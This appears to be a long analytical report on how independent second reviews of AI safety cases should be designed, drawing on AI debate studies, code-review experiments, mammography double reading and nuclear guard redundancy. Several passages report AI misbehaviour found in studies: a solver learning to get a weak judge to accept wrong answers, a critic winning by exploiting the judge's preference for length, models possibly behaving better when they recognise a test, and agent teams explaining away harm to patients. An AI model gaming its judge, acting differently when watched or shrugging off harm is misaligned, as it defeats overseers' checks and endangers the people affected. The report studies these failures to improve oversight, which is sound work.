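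A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the role, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

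These experiments measured how people think when they hear an objection, but they included no test to settle who was right. If a red team can produce a transcript of a model cheating, it hardly matters whether the team had expected the model to cheat. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that are hard to test, such as a claim that the safety case leaves out an important risk. Developers can easily dismiss such a claim from someone whose job is to object, so a reviewer with real doubts may be the better choice to raise it.

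### When an opposing advocate helps a judge

AI researchers study opposition through *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a person or weaker model judges between them. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from experiments in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge could not see the evidence, while Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything.

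In many of these experiments, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

The largest recent experiment with human judges suggests that the advantage of debate over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The published breakdown implies that judges in the consultancies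 were right 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded in the same way to a more reliable adviser, consultancy would have done better than debate when the adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern for little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have been a recovery from an unlucky start. AI judges benefited less consistently. When the researchers assigned the judges no beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90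 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues removed the artificial handicap on the single adviser by letting it defend an answer it had worked out itself. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model in each pair arguing and the weaker one judging. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two.

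Adding a critic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. One judge that did not benefit had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it heard from a single adviser, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when a critic was present. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that relying on a critical review without checking it is risky.

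For the three pairs that benefited, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. If the critics had only objected more readily, judges would have rejected more right answers too, so the critics had contributed information. Their freedom to agree probably made their objections more credible. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a board that receives a developer's safety case may get most of the benefit from a single good critique.

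### False alarms from AI critics

A critic rewarded only for winning may learn to win without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. The critic received a higher reward when a weaker model, acting as judge, rejected the solution. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer criticisms.

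Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this but left less room for careful explanation. Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With the restricted critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

It is hard to measure how often AI critics reject good work, because work labelled good may contain real faults. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models rejected many correct programs, and often rejected more when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with newer models and found that the original test code had never run its checks for one of the three sets of programs. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed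 an audit of the labels.

Under the original scoring, reviewers asked to explain and fix programs rejected an average of 60.7 per cent of the supposedly correct ones in Jin and Chen's study and 20.3 per cent in Farrag's. Correcting the labels lowered Farrag's figure to 5.9 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent when reviewers gave only a verdict. Reviewers missed about 1 per cent of buggy programs either way. Asking for a fix is constructive, but it slightly increased false alarms, perhaps because it suggests that there is something to fix.

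When faults are rare, even a 5.9 per cent false-alarm rate means that many of the rejected programs are correct. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, reviewers who explain and fix will reject about five correct programs along with nearly all the buggy ones. If only one in 100 is buggy, they will reject about six correct programs for each buggy one. Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI reviewers on whole scientific papers and measured false-positive rates below 10 per cent for most of them. Mathematical objections were the main source of false positives.

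Small changes to a reviewer's instructions can have large effects on what it flags. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) added one sentence telling an AI auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover. The auditor then flagged 30.9 percentage points more of the defective programs, but also 20.7 points more of the correct ones.

Dong got a better trade-off between false alarms and missed defects by giving the auditor a more precise task, judging one step of a scientific program instead of the whole problem. The share of correct programs it flagged fell from 68.7 to 36.0 per cent, while the share of defective programs it flagged fell from 87.7 to 72.8 per cent. Defective programs were therefore twice as likely to be flagged as correct ones, up from 1.3 times. These rates are approximate because some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong.

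An adversarial reviewer can reduce false alarms by trying to refute the first reviewer's objections but not its endorsements. False reports of security flaws seriously burden software maintainers. The curl project closed its reward programme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5 per cent. Agarwal (2026, *Refute-or-Promote*) had AI agents search software for flaws and other agents try to refute each reported flaw. The refuters rejected about 79 per cent of roughly 171 reports before any reached a maintainer.

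Most of these reports have no answer key, so the 79 per cent does not measure accuracy. Ten agents unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that did not exist, and the mistake was discovered only when another agent compiled and tested the software. In another case, the agents unanimously rejected a report of a vulnerability that was later publicly recognised. Agarwal's method now requires a test before disclosure, which is a better safeguard than having more reviewers read the same argument.

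### Reviewers who help with the repair

A constructive reviewer can get a fault repaired sooner by explaining it and perhaps suggesting a fix. When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1 per cent of their fixes passed the program's tests. Developers also have more reason to share records with someone who will help them. In METR's 2025 review, a question about how Claude had been trained led Anthropic to investigate and correct its own report.

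Fixing the problems a second reviewer finds can make the first review look better than it was. Anthropic dealt with many of METR's objections before publication, so readers need the count METR disclosed from its earlier draft to judge how much Anthropic's own checks had missed.

The greater danger is that a reviewer who helped design a fix later checks their own work. If they misunderstood the fault, the same misunderstanding can shape both the fix and the test of whether it worked. Farrag's fixes passed less often on the programs with the strictest tests, at 85.1 per cent. In one of Agarwal's projects, a model from a different family found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the original family had approved.

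Defenders of constructive review can reply that nobody has to do both jobs. One reviewer can help with the repairs while another, who had no part in them, tries to break the result. Alternatively, a reviewer can first attack a frozen version of the system and record every objection, then help the developer with repairs, which someone else checks. Either arrangement costs more and needs another qualified reviewer, which is an obstacle while so few organisations can evaluate the most capable models. A developer that can't afford to have every repair checked could reserve the fresh reviewer for the ones on which the safety case most depends.

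### Collaboration between opponents

Opponents can also work together to resolve their disagreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on expert-level questions where two AI advisers had given different answers and exactly one was right. The advisers either debated or worked together to find the specific point behind their disagreement, in which case they could change their minds. Weak AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after the collaborative exchange and 49.2 per cent after a debate. Stronger judges were right about three percentage points more often after a debate.

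Much of that advantage came from avoiding the harm done by debate. Judges who saw separate arguments from two advisers who had not interacted were right 57.0 per cent of the time. The collaborating advisers agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The judges therefore almost never corrected a wrong answer that the advisers had agreed on. If two safety reviewers settle their differences in private, a decision-maker could likewise fail to catch the mistakes they agree on.

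In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree reduce this risk by designing a test together to settle the disagreement and agreeing beforehand what each result would mean. The critic then can't switch to a new objection after a good result, and the defender can't explain away a bad one.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

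Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The exercise showed that the groups were closer on a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the worried group 40 per cent. It clarified where they disagreed but did not settle who was right about this century.

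A narrower dispute would suit the method better. For example, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could agree in advance which results would show whether newer Claude models attack outsiders less often because of better training or because they recognise that they are being tested.

### Matching the stance to the first review

Whether a second review should be adversarial or constructive depends on which error the first reviewer more likely made and on whether the developer can still make changes.

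| First review | Second review that suits it |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff passed a finished system | Adversarial, looking for faults they missed |
| A red team or automated search reported many faults | Adversarial, trying to refute or reproduce each reported fault |
| The developer's staff assessed an early version or a draft safety case | Constructive, with a different person checking the repairs |
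| Earlier reviewers disagree on something they could test | Adversarial collaboration |

METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, after Anthropic had judged the risk very low and released the model. A review at that stage normally calls for an adversarial reviewer. METR's largely constructive approach improved the report, but its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion would have been stronger evidence if it had tried hard to refute that conclusion.

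## What changes when each reviewer knows of the other

When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it already knew that Anthropic had judged the risk very low. Knowing of another reviewer can change a review in three ways. The second reviewer may defer to the first verdict and drop an objection that its own evidence supports. It may also look less carefully because someone has already checked, and the first reviewer may do the same because someone else will check later. Deference and reduced effort need different remedies, because deference hides evidence that the second reviewer has found, while reduced effort leaves evidence unfound.

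### Deference and information cascades

Suppose that an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that two reviewers each gather evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The first says "safe", which makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of safety. The second reviewer's own evidence says "unsafe", which multiplies those odds by 3/7:

(7/3) × (3/7) = 1

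The odds are even again, so the second reviewer has no reason to prefer either verdict and may side with the first to avoid a dispute. A reviewer who habitually does this says "safe" whatever their evidence shows, because favourable evidence would also lead them to say "safe". Their verdict carries no information, so the chance that the system is unsafe stays at 30 per cent. The evidence itself would have raised that chance to 50 per cent or lowered it to 15.5 per cent, and carried 0.10 bits of information on average. A reader who doesn't know about the habit will underestimate the risk, taking two "safe" verdicts to mean a 15.5 per cent chance that the system is unsafe.

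Longer lines of reviewers can go wrong in the same way. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which people do best to follow those before them, regardless of their own information. In its basic model, people toss a coin when the evidence for each choice is equal. If the first two reviewers both say "safe", the third will therefore say "safe" even after finding contrary evidence, and so will every later reviewer. The paper's formula implies that, when each reviewer's own evidence is 70 per cent accurate, a long line of reviewers settles on the wrong verdict about 25 per cent of the time. A majority vote among nine such reviewers judging separately would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

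Cascades are fragile because one better-informed person can break them. If the second reviewer's evidence were right 80 per cent of the time, an "unsafe" finding would mean a 63 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, and the reviewer would have good reason to object. So when verdicts are open, it helps to put the more accurate reviewer second.

A more general remedy is for reviewers to share their findings as well as their verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only what others decided with people who also see the private information behind each decision. In the second case, others see contrary evidence even when the person who found it goes along with the majority, and enough of it will reverse the consensus. Reviewers can get this benefit by writing down their findings before they learn the first verdict.

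The remedy matters even more when most systems are sound. In the running example, if the first reviewer passes a system and an independent second reviewer flags it, the chance of a serious fault is still only 16.5 per cent. If the developer asks the second reviewer whether the system is probably safe, all things considered, an honest reviewer will say yes whether or not they flagged it. The developer should instead ask what the reviewer's own evidence shows.

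In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt compared people who answered questions independently with people exposed to social influence. In four sessions in March 2017, the majority was right on 24, 24, 21 and 22 of 25 questions when people answered independently, and on 21, 17, 19 and 21 when they were exposed to social influence.

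### Blind and informed second readings

In English breast cancer screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For 34 per cent of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0 per cent if it was visible, so seeing the decision reduced disagreement by about a seventh.

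Second readers did not defer in the same way when the first reader saw nothing wrong. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had not recalled, second readers recalled 2.33 per cent when they did not know the first reader's decision and 2.32 per cent when they did. About 95 per cent of first readings end without a recall, so the second reader learns little from hearing of another. This is somewhat reassuring for reviews of AI systems, because a reviewer usually expects the developer to have passed its own system and may not be much swayed by hearing that it did.

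Most centres used a single method throughout, so differences between centres may explain part of the result. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blind. Blinding made no clear difference to the number of cancers found, although 22.1 per cent of women recalled under blind reading had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent under informed reading.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study with a stronger design, in which one screening programme alternated monthly between blind and informed second readings. Across 87,487 mammograms, the programme caught 83 per cent of cancers with blind readings and 76 per cent with informed ones. False alarms were also more common with blind readings, affecting 2.6 per cent of women compared with 2.2 per cent.

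Blind reading increased recalls in the Netherlands and reduced them in England, probably because the two programmes handled disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so more disagreements meant more recalls. English centres sent disagreements to an arbitrator, so a second reader who knew the first reader's decision and went along with a doubtful recall kept the case from someone who might have overruled it. The effect of deference therefore depends on what happens after two reviewers disagree.

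Even a blind second reader adds limited information. According to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader found 616 cancers among 99,013 screenings. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer, which is between six and seven false alarms for each additional cancer.

Forensic examiners appear to defer more than radiologists. The field study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times larger when the second worked blind. If informed examiners disagreed in 5 per cent of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 21 per cent. Agreement between informed examiners is therefore weak confirmation, although more disagreement does not prove that blind examiners are more accurate.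 Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which examiners wrongly matched two cartridge cases to one gun. Informed verification made the problem worse, and an outside expert discovered the error.

Knowing another examiner's conclusion does not always cause mistakes. In a 2009 experiment that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites, fingerprint specialists saw conclusions supposedly from a famous expert. The conclusions influenced the specialists but did not lead them to make errors. NIST considers the existing research insufficient to establish how such factors affect examiners' decisions.

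### How much the second reviewer checks

A second reviewer who defers to no one can still fail by never looking at the evidence that would have prompted an objection. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had participants search 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Participants had to sharpen each part of an image with the mouse, which let Cymek record how much they inspected and for how long. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a pair.

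When partners could not see each other's marks, Cymek found no loss of effort among first or second inspectors. In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the images, second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the 9 targets, about the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone.

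Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found larger effects. People who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen after a less reliable colleague. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants also had other tasks, second inspectors who knew about the first checked substantially less. An AI system as the first reviewer may have a similar effect. Pinker, in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, describes an experiment in which people found 4.2 of 5 errors when working alone and 3.2 when they thought a robot was helping.

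Effort matters for AI reviewers too. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), which tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as code reviewers, each model caught more wrong patches at higher effort settings. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested whether what a reviewer knows about the earlier work changes how thoroughly it checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. The experimenter planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. On those terms, checking everything saves time if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contain an error.

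The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. When it knew the true error rate was 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. When it knew the rate was 5 per cent, it checked every line in 54 per cent of reviews, and at 10 per cent or above it always checked every line. It rarely checked only some of the lines, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

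Lijo then told the reviewer that 3 per cent of briefs had errors when the true figure was 30 per cent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was told the correct rate. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came entirely from checking less and not from deference, which would have meant seeing the error and leaving it in.

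Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped in Lijo's study, and 17.5 per cent of briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified but checked nothing. In another part of the study, the reviewer had no information about who had drafted the briefs, and it checked every line of all 20. Leaving out a claim about the first reviewer's reliability may therefore work better than attaching a warning to it. Lijo tested only one model and wrote the costs into its instructions, so other reviewers may respond less mechanically.

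Adjusting effort to the quality of earlier work is often sensible, but it has an odd consequence. In Lijo's mathematical model, q is the share of work that reaches the second reviewer with a fault, κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is there, R is the time needed to repair it, and c is the cost in minutes if it gets through. The best checking time and the resulting fault rate are

checking time = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

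share of work with a fault after checking = q†

Both apply as long as q is above q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85 per cent. If a better first reviewer cuts the share of faulty work from 10 to 2 per cent, the second reviewer reduces checking from about 12 minutes to 4. The result is no safer, because 0.85 per cent of the work is still faulty after the second review.

If the second reviewer trusts the first too much, the result is less safe. If 10 per cent of the work is faulty and the second reviewer believes that only 1 per cent is, 8.5 per cent will still be faulty after the check. These figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer's chance of finding a fault rises steadily with time but never reaches certainty. In the experiment, by contrast, nine lookups were enough to find everything.

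### What the first reviewer does when a second will follow

There is less evidence that first reviewers put in less effort. Cymek's first inspectors did not. Those who knew their partner would see their marks worked slightly longer than people working alone, though this could have been chance. A first reviewer who expects a colleague to see every mistake has a reason to be careful.

Reviewers who know of each other seem more likely to slack off when nobody can tell who did what. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people shared the job of monitoring an automated system. Those who expected no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback worked about as hard as people working alone, and their teams did better. If a company scores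 only the joint result of two reviews, both reviewers have an excuse to leave the tedious work to each other.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same problem in AI agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, running on the same model.

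Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix the problem. It also recorded whether agents who saw the harm passed responsibility to someone else or explained the harm away. Teams using Mythos Preview tested less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it after discovering it.

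The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that gain remained after statistically adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
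| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

The three behaviours account for most of the single agent's advantage, as we would expect if responsibility was diffused across the team. But the annotating model knew how each program had performed, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly.

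Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions asked reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety or requiring them to report concerns to the manager didn't reliably close it either. The group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

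The most reliable remedy combined a document setting out the safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent who was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. The document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, since it barely changed how often they tested the program. The agents were builders, all based on Claude models, so the results may not apply fully to outside reviewers. Still, they suggest that when a safety case is divided among several specialists, someone must be responsible for judging whether the whole system is safe.

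### Sagan's case against more safeguards

In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons to doubt that more guards make nuclear facilities safer. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act (diffusion of responsibility), each new guard could be an infiltrator who defeats the whole force, and people who feel better protected may take greater risks. AI review could have similar problems. Every additional reviewer with a copy of a model's weights could leak them, and a developer might release a riskier model because an outsider has promised to review it.

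Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how sharply each guard's performance falls. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn recalculated the total from the same starting point, but had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

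| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, the second guard helps. Shirking alone would make a second reviewer harmful only if the loss of effort were large. If two reviewers would each find 80 per cent of faults alone and their errors are independent, the pair does worse than one reviewer working alone only if each one's catch rate falls below 55 per cent. With an error correlation of 0.5, a fall below 69 per cent is enough. A 25 per cent loss, like the one in the automation experiment, would bring each reviewer down to 60 per cent, which would cancel the benefit for the correlated pair but not for the independent one.

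*Redundancy and Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of free riding. In the model, adding people always reduces each person's effort, but the system need not become less reliable if a small drop in effort is enough to ease the burden of checking.

Sagan's argument also fails if reviewers make each other more effective. Bunn's example is the rule that two people must be present whenever one insider could cause a catastrophe. A very small guard force can't follow that rule. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan found that infiltration made security worse because the ability to control guards did not grow with their number. Shirking added to the damage, but a false sense of safety did not by itself make additional guards reduce security. This suggests that a developer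 should expand its ability to vet and supervise reviewers before adding more.

Bunn points out that Sagan never recommended against hiring more guards and that neither of them could settle the matter by reasoning alone. Nuclear facilities already stage mock attacks, which could show how guard forces of different sizes perform.

### When to share the first verdict

Keeping reviewers apart wastes effort if both examine the same things. Suppose a system has 100 components with one fault in each. The first reviewer has examined 60 of them and found 80 per cent of the faults in those 60, leaving 52 faults in the system. The second reviewer has time for 40 components and is equally thorough. They will find about 17 of the remaining faults if they choose components at random, but can find 32 if they know which ones the first reviewer skipped.

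To get this benefit, the second reviewer needs to know what the first reviewer examined, but not what they concluded. Detailed results can narrow the second reviewer's attention, as summaries of an earlier audit did for the AI investigator in *AuditBench*. The benefit is smaller if the first reviewer skipped components because they were unlikely to have faults.

The second reviewer sometimes needs to know the first reviewer's verdict. They must know about a reported fault to try to reproduce or refute it, and if the fault is dangerous, they can start on it at once. Sharing may also reduce false alarms. Cymek's informed second inspectors raised 0.4 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, and informed pairs found almost as many targets as blind pairs. There is a good case for sharing if the first reviewer is reliable and false alarms do a lot of harm.

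### Blind first, open afterwards

A review can get most of both benefits by releasing information in stages, which forensic scientists call sequential unmasking. The second reviewer starts with the system, the raw evidence and perhaps a list of what the first reviewer examined. The developer holds back the first reviewer's verdict, the reasons for it and any claim about that reviewer's reliability. The second reviewer then records each finding, how strongly it points to a fault, and what they did not check. Someone other than the two reviewers keeps a dated copy.

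Only then do the reviewers exchange verdicts and reasons. Either may change their mind, but the original findings stay on the record beside the revised ones, with an explanation for each change. They can use the remaining time for their disagreements and anything neither has examined. Someone responsible for the whole system decides what to do about unresolved disagreements. Both reviewers should know from the start that their findings will be assessed individually, because knowing this kept up people's effort in the automation experiment.

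The blind stage need not create much extra work. In the English screening data, readers disagreed about 3.57 per cent of women when the second reader was blind and 3.37 per cent otherwise, so arbitrators had two more cases per 1,000 women with blind reading. Reviewers would probably disagree more often about whole AI systems than readers do about mammograms, and each disagreement would take longer to resolve.

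Complete blinding is often impossible. A reviewer who examines a model already on sale knows the developer passed it. A review of a written safety case also has to include the argument, which usually makes the conclusion obvious. Anthropic could still send METR the evidence for a risk report and ask for its own estimate before sending the argument and the risk rating. AI reviewers are easier to blind, because a developer can start a new instance that has never seen the first verdict.

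The same procedure can prevent a cascade within a review team. METR's staff did not all agree about how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. If each of them had written down an estimate before the team discussed the evidence, METR could publish the spread of those estimates without revealing anything Anthropic had redacted.

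## Authority and timing: when a finding can still change the decision

A second review, even one that is blind and carefully recorded, prevents no harm if the developer has already released the AI system or would release it whatever the review found. How much a finding matters depends on who decides, what they would lose by each choice, and whether they can still change the decision.

### What a verdict is worth

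The *value of information* is the expected loss that a decision-maker avoids because the information changes a choice:

value = lowest expected loss without the verdict − average of the lowest expected loss after each possible verdict

In the running example, the first reviewer has passed 830 systems, of which 20 have a serious fault, so each has a 2.4 per cent chance of having one. Suppose that releasing a faulty system causes a loss of 100 and holding back a sound one causes a loss of 5. Releasing a system then has an expected loss of 2.4 and holding it back has an expected loss of 4.9 (0.976 × 5), so without more information the developer should release it.

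A second reviewer with independent errors flags 97 of these systems, 16 of them faulty. A flagged system has a 16.5 per cent chance of a fault, so releasing it would cost 16.5 on average, and holding it back would cost 4.2. The developer should now hold back the flagged systems and release the 733 that pass again. The developer still releases four faulty systems, at a cost of 400, and holds back 81 sound ones, at a cost of 405. The total is 805, or 0.97 per system, compared with 2.41 without the second review, so the second verdict is worth 1.44 per system.

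If the error correlation is 0.5, the second reviewer flags 8 faulty systems and 40.5 sound ones on average. The total loss is 1,402.5, or 1.69 per system, and the verdict is worth 0.72, half as much as before.

Now suppose that holding back a sound system causes a loss of 25, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a similar one. The average loss from holding back a flagged system would then be 20.9, compared with 16.5 from releasing it. The developer should therefore release every system, whatever the second reviewer concludes. The verdict still removes as much uncertainty as before, but it is worth nothing because it no longer affects what the developer does.

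In general, the developer should hold a system back when the chance of a fault is above

cost of holding back a sound system / (cost of holding back a sound system + cost of releasing a faulty one)

This threshold is 4.8 per cent when the loss from holding back is 5, and 20 per cent when the loss is 25. The best kind of second reviewer depends on the threshold. The table uses the three reviewers from the comparison of adversarial and constructive review, who are equally discerning and differ only in how readily they object.

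| The second reviewer objects | Chance of a fault if flagged | Value if holding back costs 5 | Value if holding back costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly sure | 42% | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| On moderate suspicion | 16.5% | 1.44 | 0 |
| On slight suspicion | 6.8% | 0.73 | 0 |

A developer under heavy pressure to release will act only on strong objections, so a reviewer who raises every slight suspicion has no effect. The reviewer needs to support an objection with evidence such as a repeatable demonstration of the fault.

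When delay does little harm, the second reviewer's endorsements matter instead. If holding back a sound system counts as a loss of only 1, the developer should hold back each of the 830 systems until a second reviewer passes it. The second verdict is then worth 0.40 per system, because it lets the developer release most of the sound ones.

### Advice and vetoes

These calculations treat all the losses as the developer's own. In practice, the developer bears the loss from a delay, while much of the harm from a faulty system may fall on other people. Suppose that releasing a faulty system causes a total loss of 100, of which the developer bears only 20, and that holding back a sound system loses the developer 5. After a flag, the developer loses 3.3 on average by releasing the system and 4.2 by holding it back, so it releases the system even if it believes everything the reviewer told it. This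 is the best argument for giving a reviewer a veto, since the evidence would have to be much stronger to change the developer's choice.

Medicine has a long record of how decision-makers respond to reviewers who have no veto. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some new drugs, but does not have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021*, found that the FDA approved the drug after 97 per cent of favourable votes, but also after 33 per cent of unfavourable ones.

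The 67 per cent does not measure the committees' influence, because FDA staff study the same trials and might have refused many of those drugs even without a vote. On the other hand, a company can return with new data after an unfavourable vote, so a later approval does not always mean that the FDA ignored the committee. The FDA also doesn't sell the drugs, so it has less reason to reject advice than an AI developer whose own product is under review.

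If a developer acted on two-thirds of objections, regardless of which were right, the independent reviewer's value would fall from 1.44 to 0.96. A veto would bring it back to 1.44 if nothing else changed, but it would also affect how people behave during the review. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and looked into how it had trained Claude Opus 4 because METR asked. A developer has less reason to cooperate in these ways with a reviewer who can stop a release.

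The reviewer may become more guarded too. METR could mark one of Anthropic's claims "uncertain" and still agree with the overall conclusion, but a reviewer with a veto eventually has to say yes or no. If they expect the company to fight a refusal, they may describe a serious doubt as a minor one. If they expect blame for any later accident, they may refuse whenever they are unsure. Suppose these pressures cut the number of faulty systems the reviewer catches from 16 to 12, with the same false alarms. The binding verdict would then be worth 0.96, no more than advice that the developer follows two-thirds of the time.

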